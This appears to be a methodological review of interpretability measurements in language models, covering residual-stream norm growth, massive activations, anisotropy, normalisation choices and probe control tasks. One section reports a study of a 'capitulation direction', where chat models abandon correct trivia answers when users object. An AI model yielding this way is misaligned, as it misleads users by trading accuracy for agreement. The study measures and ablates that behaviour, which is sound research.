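Each layer works on a normalised copy of the stream, so a longer stream does not by itself produce a longer output. Either later layers have larger weights, or something about the stream's direction, such as the number of features in it, makes the outputs larger. In GPT-2 XL the evidence mostly favours the weights. The matrices through which attention writes to the stream grow at about the same rate as attention's output. Random inputs of equal length, fed into the feed-forward networks, also produce outputs that grow at the same rate as the model's own between layers 30 and 43. This second test is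 imperfect because random inputs activate about four times as many neurons as real ones and produce much larger outputs.

LayerNorm is a plausible reason that training produces such weights. To erase an old component, a layer has to write its exact negative, but the layer reads only a normalised copy, from which it can't recover the component's length. It is easier to write new information slightly larger than the old, so that the old matters less and less. However, the streams of some Pythia models shrink, so their layers evidently do cancel some of what came before, which counts against a strict version of this explanation.

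Adding layer outputs to the residual stream also increases its norm, as the algebra showed. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) reports that standard models reached norms up to 120 times those of a modified design that does not depend on the norm. Both explanations apply to the whole stream, whatever the text is about.

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, confirmed that activations grew exponentially with depth in every model they tested. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. The pattern of growth differed even between models from the same family, so a correction fitted to one model may not suit others in its family.

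Average growth rates can also hide large differences between layers. *Intrinsic Structure*, the source of the 32.6% per layer for Qwen3-8B-Base, reports that the whole stream grew only by a factor of 4.4. Compounding 32.6% over 36 layers would give a factor of about 26,000. Both figures can be right only if a few layers lengthen the stream enormously and others shorten it again.

### Groups of prompts that drift apart

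The distance between two groups of prompts also tends to grow with depth. Vu and Nguyen found this in all their models when they compared 416 harmful instructions with 512 harmless ones. At each layer, they took the last token's activation after normalisation and projected it onto that layer's own mean-difference vector.

Normalisation had already removed the growth of the residual stream, so that growth cannot explain the result. The learned rescaling might explain part of it, because Vu and Nguyen recorded the activations after rescaling, and the multipliers differ between layers.

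The length of Vu and Nguyen's difference vectors rose through the early and middle layers, peaked at an intermediate depth and then declined slightly. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it jumped again near the final layer. Vu and Nguyen suspect that a filtering step just before the model produces a token causes this jump, and they excluded that point when choosing a steering direction. Being close to the output would also explain the jump, since the model is about to refuse one group of requests and comply with the other.

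The difference between two prompts' activations can grow with depth even when the prompts ask for the same thing. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) measured the squared distance between the two sets of activations divided by the squared size of the first set, which is close to a squared relative norm. This increased with depth in all six groups of prompt pairs, including pairs in which both prompts asked about the same attribute in similarly specific terms. A relative norm that grows with depth is therefore weak evidence about any particular concept. A researcher would have to show that it grows more than it does for unrelated pairs of prompts.

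### Is the concept in the direction or the length?

If activations on positive reviews were longer than activations on negative ones, a probe could use length alone to tell them apart. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this possibility in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA for truthfulness, SST-2 and IMDB for sentiment, and CivilComments for toxicity. For each model and dataset they trained three linear probes:

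- one on the raw activation $h$
- one on the activation scaled to unit length, $h/\lVert h\rVert$, which keeps only its direction
- one on the single number $\lVert h\rVert$, which keeps only its length

The table gives the accuracy of the three probes in that order, in per cent. Guessing would score about 50.

| Model | TruthfulQA | SST-2 | CivilComments | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 73.6 / 74.0 / 56.2 | 88.9 / 88.9 / 51.0 | 78.6 / 78.4 / 48.1 | 83.6 / 83.8 / 51.0 |
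| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 66.2 / 66.5 / 56.1 | 87.5 / 87.5 / 52.9 | 76.1 / 76.5 / 54.6 | 79.5 / 79.9 / 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.1 / 70.1 / 57.9 | 91.5 / 91.4 / 51.0 | 80.6 / 80.2 / 52.9 | 87.3 / 86.9 / 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.4 / 80.6 / 51.5 | 92.8 / 93.0 / 49.7 | 84.0 / 84.0 / 56.8 | 88.9 / 88.9 / 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.6 / 81.1 / 53.8 | 92.5 / 92.4 / 53.4 | 84.0 / 83.9 / 53.1 | 88.5 / 88.4 / 47.9 |
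| Gemma-2-9B-it | 57.6 / 58.4 / 51.7 | 71.6 / 71.0 / 48.8 | 65.9 / 65.0 / 46.6 | 75.4 / 74.5 / 51.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 86.0 / 85.5 / 50.5 | 92.0 / 92.5 / 45.2 | 83.9 / 84.5 / 47.1 | 91.2 / 91.0 / 52.4 |

Scaling to unit length never changed the accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points, and the average change over the 28 comparisons was less than 0.1. In Aparin and Gaintseva's plots of accuracy against layer, the raw and unit-length curves nearly coincided. The norm-only probes averaged 51.9%. They did slightly better on TruthfulQA, at 54.0%, so length may be weakly informative there.

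These results make norm growth an unlikely cause of a peak in probe accuracy. If growth affected the probe because the groups differed in length, the norm-only probe would have done well, but it did not. Longer activations could also make training easier, for instance because a penalty on large weights matters less when the inputs are large, but the raw probe would then have beaten the unit-length one, which didn't happen either.

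Probes compare texts within a layer, where growth affects both groups alike, but raw-norm curves compare different layers, so growth can distort them. In GPT-2 XL, a mean-difference vector that grew in proportion to the residual stream would become nearly five times as long between layers 5 and 41, even if probes were no more accurate at layer 41 than at layer 5.

A linear probe on activation length alone can detect only that one group's activations tend to be longer. It would miss a concept that made some activations unusually long and others unusually short. The experiment also covers only sentiment, toxicity and truthfulness, and length may matter more for other concepts.

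Aparin and Gaintseva also measured how much norms vary between texts. At 75% depth, the norm at the last prompt token had a standard deviation of 6% to 9% of its mean in the Llama and Qwen models, averaged over ten kinds of text. Some clustering of norms is expected for vectors with thousands of entries. If the 4,096 entries of Llama-3.1-8B's stream were independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation would be 1.1% of the mean. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, likewise found that norms cluster tightly at a given layer in eighteen models from six families.

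Gemma-2-9B-it was the exception in Aparin and Gaintseva's measurements, with 52.7%. They attribute this to the extra normalisation that Gemma applies after its attention and feed-forward networks. Gemma's probes were also the least accurate on all four datasets. Scaling activations to unit length didn't improve their accuracy, so the variation in norms probably doesn't explain it.

### Dimensions and tokens that dwarf the rest

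In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Aparin and Gaintseva found that the standard deviation of the activation norm was 7.2% of the mean for last tokens alone, but 478.8% when they pooled all prompt tokens. The increase comes mainly from the first token, whose activation can be hundreds or thousands of times as long as the others.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these massive activations appear and disappear. A feed-forward network in an early layer writes extreme values into a few dimensions of the first token, or of another token with little meaning, such as a delimiter. These values stay in the residual stream until one or a few layers near the end cancel them by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the extreme values appear at layer 2 and are cancelled at layer 31. In Qwen3 8B, which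 has 36 layers, they appear at layer 7 and are cancelled at layers 35 and 36.

The spike arises because the feed-forward network's output in these dimensions is roughly proportional to the square of the input's component along one direction. This component is small for most tokens, so their output in these dimensions stays small. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that the spike begins in a single layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a single entry of the network's input controls the spike, which appears once that entry passes a threshold.

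These spikes depend little on the text, and Sun and colleagues describe them as nearly constant vectors that work like extra parameters of the model. They can still contaminate a mean-difference vector. Suppose the opening marker's activation has a norm of 10,000, ordinary tokens have a norm of 10, and the average is taken over all tokens. The marker then contributes a vector of norm 100 to the average in texts of 100 tokens, but only 80 in texts of 125 tokens. If one group has the shorter texts and the other the longer ones, the difference vector gains a component of norm 20 from text length alone, twice the norm of an ordinary activation. In Llama 2 7B this component would appear at layer 2 and vanish at layer 31, so it could be mistaken for a concept that the model represents throughout its middle layers. If all the texts have the same length, the marker's contribution cancels exactly,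 because the marker comes first, no other token can influence it, and its activation is the same in every text.

Massive activations also account for much of the anisotropy in middle layers. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a lower bound on $p_1$, the share of the activations' total squared length that lies along their single most important direction:

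$$p_1 \geq \frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}$$

Here $c$ is the squared length of the first token divided by the summed squared lengths of the others, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the others align with it. In a text of 500 tokens whose first token is 100 times as long as each of the others, $c$ is about 20, so at least 95% of the total squared length lies along one direction, even if the other 499 tokens point in all directions equally.

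Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues then removed the spike from Llama 3 8B by deleting the first layer's feed-forward output at the first token. That token's norm stayed within twice that of the other tokens. An entropy score, which measures how evenly the activations spread over directions, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. Much of this anisotropy is therefore irrelevant to researchers who use only the last token of each text.

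Ordinary tokens have milder outliers too. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) counted the dimensions whose activations ever exceeded 6 in absolute value in a model with 200 million parameters. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such dimensions out of 1,280, and the outliers grew with depth.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah then trained a version with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original, but no single dimension of its stream stood out. Outliers evidently don't have to line up with single dimensions for the model to perform well. They tentatively attribute the alignment to Adam, the training algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately for every weight.

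### Vectors that all point the same way

*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) recounts the early findings on anisotropy, which first attracted attention through cosine similarity. In 2019, Ethayarajh showed that the word vectors of three models, GPT-2, BERT and ELMo, all point in roughly the same direction, so that in the upper layers even unrelated words have an average cosine similarity close to 1. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few "rogue dimensions" largely determine these similarities.

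Ono and colleagues measured the effect again in the final layer of several models. Pairs of randomly chosen GPT-2 vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.997. The average was 0.954 for RoBERTa and 0.821 for BERT, compared with 0.059 for word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

A simple model shows how little of a GPT-2 vector is left for everything else. Suppose each vector is the sum of a common part $c$ and an individual part of length $s$, and the individual parts are at right angles to $c$ and to each other. The cosine similarity of two vectors is then

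$$\frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{\lVert c\rVert^2+s^2}$$

For this to equal 0.997, the individual part must be about 5.5% as long as the common part. The common part cancels in a mean-difference vector, so it does not affect the raw norm. But it makes up almost all of the relative norm's denominator, so a difference as long as a text's whole individual part would have a relative norm of only 0.055.

Ono and colleagues corrected the vectors by whitening, which subtracts the mean and rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction. They estimated the mean and covariance from up to 100,000 Wikipedia samples per model. GPT-2's average similarity fell from 0.997 to 0.001. Subtracting the mean would remove most of the similarity by itself, so this drop shows little about the benefit of equalising the variances.

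Whitening raised the correlation between GPT-2's cosine similarities and human ratings from 0.263 to 0.620 on WordSim-353, a set of word pairs rated for relatedness. On a test with whole sentences, however, it lowered BERT's correlation from 0.633 to 0.578.

Whitening can also reverse a result. The study mainly examined a word-association test that compares average similarities between groups of words. Whitening changed GPT-2's score for associating musical instruments, rather than weapons, with pleasant words from −0.87 to 1.05. Of 70 combinations of model and test, 22 gained or lost statistical significance. These are cosine scores from final layers, so the numbers do not carry over to layer curves, but they show how much a comparison of groups can depend on the geometry of the representation space.

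### Six ways to normalise

The table compares the common corrections. In the formulas, $h$ is an activation at layer $\ell$, $m$ the mean activation there, $s_j$ the standard deviation of dimension $j$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix.

| Normalisation | Formula | What it removes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the mean activation norm | $\lVert v_\ell\rVert \,/\, \text{mean}\,\lVert h\rVert$ | Growth that affects all activations equally | A large common part or a few huge tokens inflate the denominator; a difference that later layers leave alone seems to fade |
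| Scale each activation to unit length | $h/\lVert h\rVert$ | All differences in length between texts, tokens and layers | A dominant dimension still sets the direction and squeezes the others; any information in the length disappears |
| Standardise each dimension | $(h_j-m_j)/s_j$ | Unequal variance between single dimensions | Chance differences in nearly constant dimensions count as much as real ones; correlations remain |
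| Subtract a common mean | $h-m$ | The part that all activations share, and with it the high cosine similarities | The mean-difference vector stays the same, so its raw norm still grows with depth |
| Drop outlier dimensions or tokens | Leave out dimension $j$ or token $t$ | Massive activations and rogue dimensions | The result depends on the cut-off, and a dropped dimension may carry part of the concept |
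| Whiten | $(\Sigma+\varepsilon I)^{-1/2}(h-m)$ | Unequal variance in all directions, including correlated ones | It amplifies noise in directions with little variance; the result depends on $\varepsilon$ and on the texts behind $\Sigma$ |

Subtracting a common mean is useful mainly as preparation for another step, such as scaling to unit length. If the mean is large, scaling first leaves the vectors in a narrow cone, while subtracting first spreads out their directions before scaling gives them all the same length.

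Whitening has a further trap. If the covariance comes from the contrast set itself, it includes the difference between the two groups, and whitening shrinks that difference along with the other large variations. For groups of equal size, a Mahalanobis distance of $D$ turns into

$$\frac{D}{\sqrt{1+D^2/4}}$$

which can never exceed 2. Layers with distances of 3 and 6 would score 1.66 and 1.90, so a sharp peak would look like a plateau. Researchers can avoid this by estimating the covariance within each group or from separate texts. The small constant $\varepsilon$, which Ono and colleagues set to 0.001, stops directions with almost no variance from blowing up. A fixed $\varepsilon$ has less effect in later layers, where growth has made all the variances larger.

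Henry divides distances by the spread within the groups because early layers tend to be more diffuse, which makes raw distances misleading. When the stream grows with depth, the absolute spread usually grows too, so dividing by it lowers the late part of the curve more than the early part.

### How the choice moves the peak

An invented model with six layers and two dimensions shows how much can depend on the correction. The first dimension is dominant, since its mean makes up nearly all of the activations' length, and its spread within each group is a fifth of that mean. The second dimension has a mean of zero over both groups together. The dimensions are uncorrelated, and the activations in each group are normally distributed. "Difference" is the mean-difference vector, and "spread" gives the standard deviations within the groups.

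| Layer | Average length | Difference | Spread | Raw norm | Relative norm | Unit length | First dimension dropped | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | (0, 0.5) | (2, 1) | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 20 | (0, 2) | (4, 2) | 2 | 0.100 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 40 | (4, 3) | (8, 2.5) | 5 | 0.125 | 0.08 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 60 | (4.8, 3.6) | (12, 2) | 6 | 0.100 | 0.06 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
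| 5 | 80 | (5.6, 4.2) | (16, 3) | 7 | 0.088 | 0.05 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 100 | (9.6, 2.8) | (20, 3.5) | 10 | 0.100 | 0.03 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

The raw norm peaks at layer 6, and subtracting a common mean does not move the peak. The relative norm peaks at layer 3. Scaling to unit length moves the peak to layer 2, and dropping the dominant dimension puts it at layer 5. The dimensions are uncorrelated, so standardising and whitening with the within-group covariance are identical, and both put the peak at layer 4.

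For example, the newer scores at layer 3 come from a difference of (4, 3). The 4 lies along the activations and only makes them longer, so scaling to unit length removes almost all of it and leaves about 3/40, or 0.08. Standardising divides the 4 by 8 and the 3 by 2.5, which gives (0.5, 1.2), a vector of length 1.3.

Which peak to report depends on what the researcher wants to know. The standardised score is the right one here for finding where a probe can best read the concept, and its maximum at layer 4 corresponds to an accuracy of 82%. The unit-length measure comes closest to showing how strong a difference the next layer receives, because RMSNorm discards the length before the layer does anything else. The peak at layer 6 shows neither of these. It comes mostly from a gap in the dominant dimension that is less than half that dimension's spread.

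Such shifts also happen in real measurements. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) estimated an effective depth for sixteen models from the geometry of their residual streams and compared each estimate with a reference value. Only Gemma-3-12b's estimate was above the reference, by 17%. At layer 7, the model's first-position activation was also 11 times the normal length. Scaling every token to unit length alone brought the estimate below the reference, and the estimates under the various controls were 27% to 42% below it. The study kept its original measurement as the main result and used the controls to check which conclusions depended on a few large activations.

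## Probe experiments with control conditions

Growing activations hardly affect probe accuracy, as the unit-length probes showed, but accuracy can still mislead when used to find a concept's layer. A probe can score well because of what it has memorised about its labelled training examples. The score at the best layer also tends to be too high because it is the highest of many. Control conditions measure how well the same procedure does when the concept cannot affect the result.

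### Random labels that follow the words

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the best-known control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers on top of its word embeddings. They trained probes to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word, so "cat" might always be tagged as a verb. ELMo cannot have learned anything about these random tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

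On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Its 0.1-point gain on the real tags may come only from a greater capacity to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy.

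The control also changed which layer ranked highest. The table gives the linear probe's scores in per cent. The untrained network has random weights and takes ELMo's word embeddings as input.

| Activations from | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

In part-of-speech tagging, accuracy peaks at layer 1 and selectivity at layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify individual words more easily at layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that the word itself is a strong clue to its part of speech. The accuracy peak may therefore come from word identity. In a second task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, selectivity was higher at layer 2 with one kind of probe (1.4 against −1.0) but slightly higher at layer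 1 with another (6.7 against 6.2).

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best solution is pure memorisation and the task hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The random tag depends only on the word, and activations contain information about the word, so a high control score can reflect the activations as well as the probe.

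In a contrast set of whole texts, random labels have to be based on something that several texts share. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, used probes to predict which activations from a written-out chain of reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gave all activations from the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position. A researcher studying sentiment could similarly give each film a random label and test the probe on unseen reviews of the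 same films. If probe performance peaks at layer 15 for both real and random labels, the peak may only show where films are easiest to recognise.

### How many labels a probe needs

Two layers can give the same accuracy even if the probe learns much faster at one of them. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, capture this with description length, the number of bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their online code, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without compression. Both sides train the same probe on that block, use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ possible labels, $B$ blocks, and $n_1$ labels in the first block, the total is

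$$L = n_1\log_2 K+\sum_{b=2}^{B}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{block }b}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_j\mid x_j)}$$

where $x_j$ is an activation, $y_j$ is its label and $q_{b-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$.

Suppose a probe is trained on 1,000 yes-or-no labels. At first it gives each correct label a probability of 0.5, so encoding a label takes 1 bit. Later it gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, and encoding a label takes about 0.15 bits. The total is about 237 bits if the probe needs 100 examples to reach that level and about 576 bits if it needs 500, although the finished probe is equally good in both cases.

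A second method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights along with the labels, so a simpler probe takes fewer bits to send. The two methods gave similar results on ELMo. The table shows the online code results for a probe with two hidden layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
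| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took 75% more bits to describe. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 also changed with the probe's random seed. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48% at layer 1 and 97.31% at layer 2, and with another it was 97.38% and 97.48%. The ranking by description length was the same for all five seeds. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to report results over several seeds and data splits, and to analyse the trend across layers as well as the peak.

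For the same model and task, layer 1 ranks first by description length, but layer 2 ranks first by Hewitt and Liang's selectivity. Description length measures how easily a probe learns the tags by any means, including recognising individual words, whereas selectivity penalises layers where words are easy to recognise. Subtracting the code length for real tags from that for random tags gives 419 kilobits at layer 1 and 602 at layer 2, so layer 2 also ranks first by this combined score.

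### What random layers already provide

The untrained network in the first table reached 96.3%, only 0.3 points below ELMo's second layer. Random layers have not learned any grammar, but they mix information from neighbouring words, which a probe can use.

Voita and Titov tested probes on seven tasks, using as a control a version of ELMo with random matrices in place of all the weights above the word embeddings. In relation classification, a probe has to work out, for example, that a shaman uses herbs as an instrument in a sentence about a cure. Accuracy was 55.8% on the embeddings alone, 69.1% at the first random layer and 75.2% at the first trained layer, so about two thirds of the rise occurred without training the layers. For labelling phrases, the corresponding scores were 75.9%, 77.6% and 86.4%, so most of the rise came from training.

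This baseline affects the height of a layer curve more than the position of its peak, at least in ELMo. The two random layers had almost identical description lengths in every task, so subtracting these from the trained layers' lengths would not change the layers' ranking. In a deep transformer the baseline may not be flat, because each random layer adds more to the residual stream and dilutes the original token vectors. Researchers would have to compute the baseline separately for each layer.

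### The dispute over BERT's processing order

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used probes to study BERT-large, a 24-layer transformer that Google trained partly to fill in missing words. They concluded that the model goes through the steps of traditional language software in order across its layers, starting with parts of speech, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

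They located each step in two ways. In one, a probe reads a weighted average of all layers and learns the weights, whose centre of gravity gives the location. In the other, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the improvement $\Delta_\ell$ that came with layer $\ell$. The location is then the average layer of improvement:

$$\bar\ell=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta_\ell}$$

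Both methods put the tasks in the same general order but at different layers. For many tasks, the largest improvements came at layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights concentrated on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues explain the early improvements by noting that a probe can guess many cases from shallow statistics and needs deeper layers only for the difficult ones.

Shortcuts can also change the apparent order of tasks. Suppose BERT resolves the easy cases of two tasks at layer 1 and the hard cases of both at layer 20. If easy cases account for 80% of the improvement in one task and 50% in the other, their average layers are 4.8 and 10.5, respectively. The first task appears to come much earlier, but only because its dataset has more easy cases.

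Tenney and colleagues called their work exploratory and found that individual sentences often break the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a city, then as an organisation, the sports team, after identifying it as the thing being smoked. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar average order in a Dutch and a multilingual BERT. However, the learned weights had several peaks and valleys, and the study advises against relying on a single best layer. Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined the evidence in 2022 and concluded that it did not firmly support a pipeline-like separation of BERT's layers.

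### A direction for giving in

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (November 2026), Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction that marks capitulation, which is when a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. They applied several controls to their mean-difference vector. They tested eight chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on a pool of 568 trivia questions. After a correct answer, the user expressed doubt, cited an authority, showed distress or appealed to what other people think, with five wordings for each type of objection. A language model then judged whether the second answer was still correct (a hold) or had become wrong (a flip). Aamir and Bin Adil fixed their hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data.

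They recorded activations at the last prompt token, just before the second answer. For each question that had produced both flips and holds, they subtracted the mean activation for holds from the mean for flips, then averaged these differences over questions. Taking the difference within each question controls for question difficulty. Models flip more often on hard questions, so a vector computed from all episodes pooled might separate hard questions from easy ones.

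To score the vector, they left out one question, recomputed the vector from the others, and projected that question's activations onto it. They repeated this for every question and computed one AUROC from all the projections. For the shuffled-label baseline, they shuffled the "flip" and "hold" labels among episodes within each question, 20 times. A vector passed if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and more than two standard deviations above the shuffled mean. As a positive control, they ran the same procedure on episodes with and without an objection, and the AUROC was 1.000 in all eight models.

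| Model | Questions with both outcomes | Best layer | Depth | AUROC | Shuffled-label threshold | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 17 | 3 | 13% | 0.678 | 0.686 | No |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61 | 23 | 82% | 0.632 | 0.580 | No |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66 | 33 | 92% | 0.617 | 0.572 | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75 | 19 | 68% | 0.778 | 0.574 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61 | 31 | 65% | 0.720 | 0.618 | Yes |
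| Llama 3.2 1B | 84 | 13 | 81% | 0.569 | 0.559 | No |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84 | 15 | 54% | 0.655 | 0.603 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 24 | 75% | 0.710 | 0.602 | Yes |

Every model except the smallest Qwen scored higher with real labels than with shuffled ones, but only the three largest reached 0.70. The best layer lies between 65% and 75% depth in those three models and anywhere from 13% to 92% in the others. We would expect this pattern if noise largely determines the best layer when the signal is weak, but eight models are too few to be sure.

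The models' behaviour changed more smoothly with size than the AUROC did. The ratio of the flip rate to the rate at which objections corrected wrong answers fell steadily from 5.0 in the smallest Qwen to 0.7 in the largest. The AUROC was flat up to 3B, jumped at 7B and fell at 14B. Aamir and Bin Adil caution that the 14B model's vector is less precise because the model gave in so rarely that they had only 123 flips.

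The positive control shows that the procedure can find a direction, but it is a very easy test, since prompts with an objection contain different text from prompts without one. The AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.70 are harder to interpret. A subtle direction might score that low because it is weak or because there were too few questions to estimate it well.

Matching by question introduced a new problem. Each question appeared only once with each type of objection, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different types. The vector could therefore reflect differences in the wording of the objections. At layer 0, where little processing of the text has taken place, 57.1% of attention heads in Qwen-7B exceeded their shuffled-label thresholds, compared with 25.0% in the middle third of the model. As a check, Aamir and Bin Adil computed a separate direction within each type of objection.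 These directions all had positive cosine similarities with one another, from 0.10 to 0.50 in Qwen-7B. This makes it unlikely that the main vector only detects wording, but the check does not control for question difficulty, which could also make the directions similar.

To test whether the models use the direction, Aamir and Bin Adil ablated it by projecting it out of the residual stream at every layer, then asked the models questions that had not been used to compute it.

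| Model | Flips before | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |

In Qwen-7B, ablation removed about a quarter of the flips. In Llama it had no detectable effect, and the interval excludes a reduction as large as Qwen-7B's. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that how far a direction exceeds the 0.70 threshold predicts whether the model uses it. Three models are weak support for this, especially since the interval for Qwen-1.5B includes a reduction of 4.8 points. They did not run the ablation on Qwen-14B, which would have been a useful further test. The Qwen-7B result is good evidence that the direction affects capitulation, but it does not single out layer 19, because the vector came from that layer but was ablated at every layer.

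### The best of many layers

Each AUROC in the study is the highest of 16 to 48 layers, and the highest of many scores is usually too high. If a single layer has a probability $\alpha$ of passing a threshold by chance, the probability that at least one of $m$ independent layers passes is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^m$$

For normally distributed scores, a threshold of two standard deviations gives a false-positive rate of $\alpha$ = 2.3% per layer. If the layers were independent, the chance of at least one false positive over 28 layers would be 48%. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 2.3%.

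Llama-1B's AUROC of 0.569 is only 0.010 above its threshold. If shuffled labels average 0.5, a single layer would score that high about 1% of the time, but the best of 16 independent layers would do so 14% of the time. The threshold is also only a rough estimate because it comes from twenty shuffles. Aamir and Bin Adil found that processing the questions in a different order moved thresholds by up to 0.02. Qwen-7B's 0.778 is more than seven standard deviations above 0.5, so choosing the best layer cannot explain it. Llama-8B's score is also clearly above chance, but it passes the 0.70 bar by only 0.010, and choosing the best layer could account for that margin.

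Aamir and Bin Adil corrected for selection when they searched up to 1,920 attention heads per model. For each of 200 shuffles of the labels, they computed the AUROC of every head and kept only the highest. The real best head then had to exceed the 95th percentile of these maxima. This accounts for similarities between heads, because every head gets the same shuffled labels. In Qwen-0.5B the best head reached 0.742, compared with 0.678 for the residual stream, but the corrected threshold was also 0.742. In Qwen-7B the best head reached 0.840 against a corrected threshold of 0.821, and twelve heads passed.

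Their registered rule nevertheless counted the Qwen-7B heads as a failure, because it also required the best head to beat its own shuffled mean by two standard deviations, a threshold of 0.924. A few extreme shuffles had inflated the standard deviation. Percentiles of the maxima don't have this problem, and the same correction would work for layers. A researcher can also choose the layer using half of the questions and report its score on the other half, although with 60 to 80 usable questions this leaves only 30 to 40 for each step.

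### The belief layer

A peak in probe accuracy that remains after all these controls still only shows where a concept is readable. In their August 2026 circuit-tracing study, Palit and colleagues therefore use the belief layer, where the average probe score rises most steeply, instead of the most accurate layer. They also require probe accuracy at that layer to be within 2% to 8% of its peak, to exclude layers where the probe works badly.

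They then traced which features in the model feed the probe at that layer and which feed the next-token prediction, and removed each set in turn. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B, with the percentage of predicted tokens that changed in brackets.

| Concept | Belief layer | Probe accuracy | Original score | Without probe-only features | Without prediction-only features | Without shared features |
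|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 22 | 90.0% | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 21 | 80.1% | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | 15 | 87.6% | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 14 | 88.2% | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

Palit and colleagues picked the probe features for their contribution to the probe score, so a change in the score after removing them mostly confirms that the selection worked. The unchanged tokens are more informative because they show that a concept can be readable without determining the next word. But the experiments removed features only at the belief layer, and without the same test at other layers, such as the most accurate one, they cannot show that the concept forms at the belief layer.

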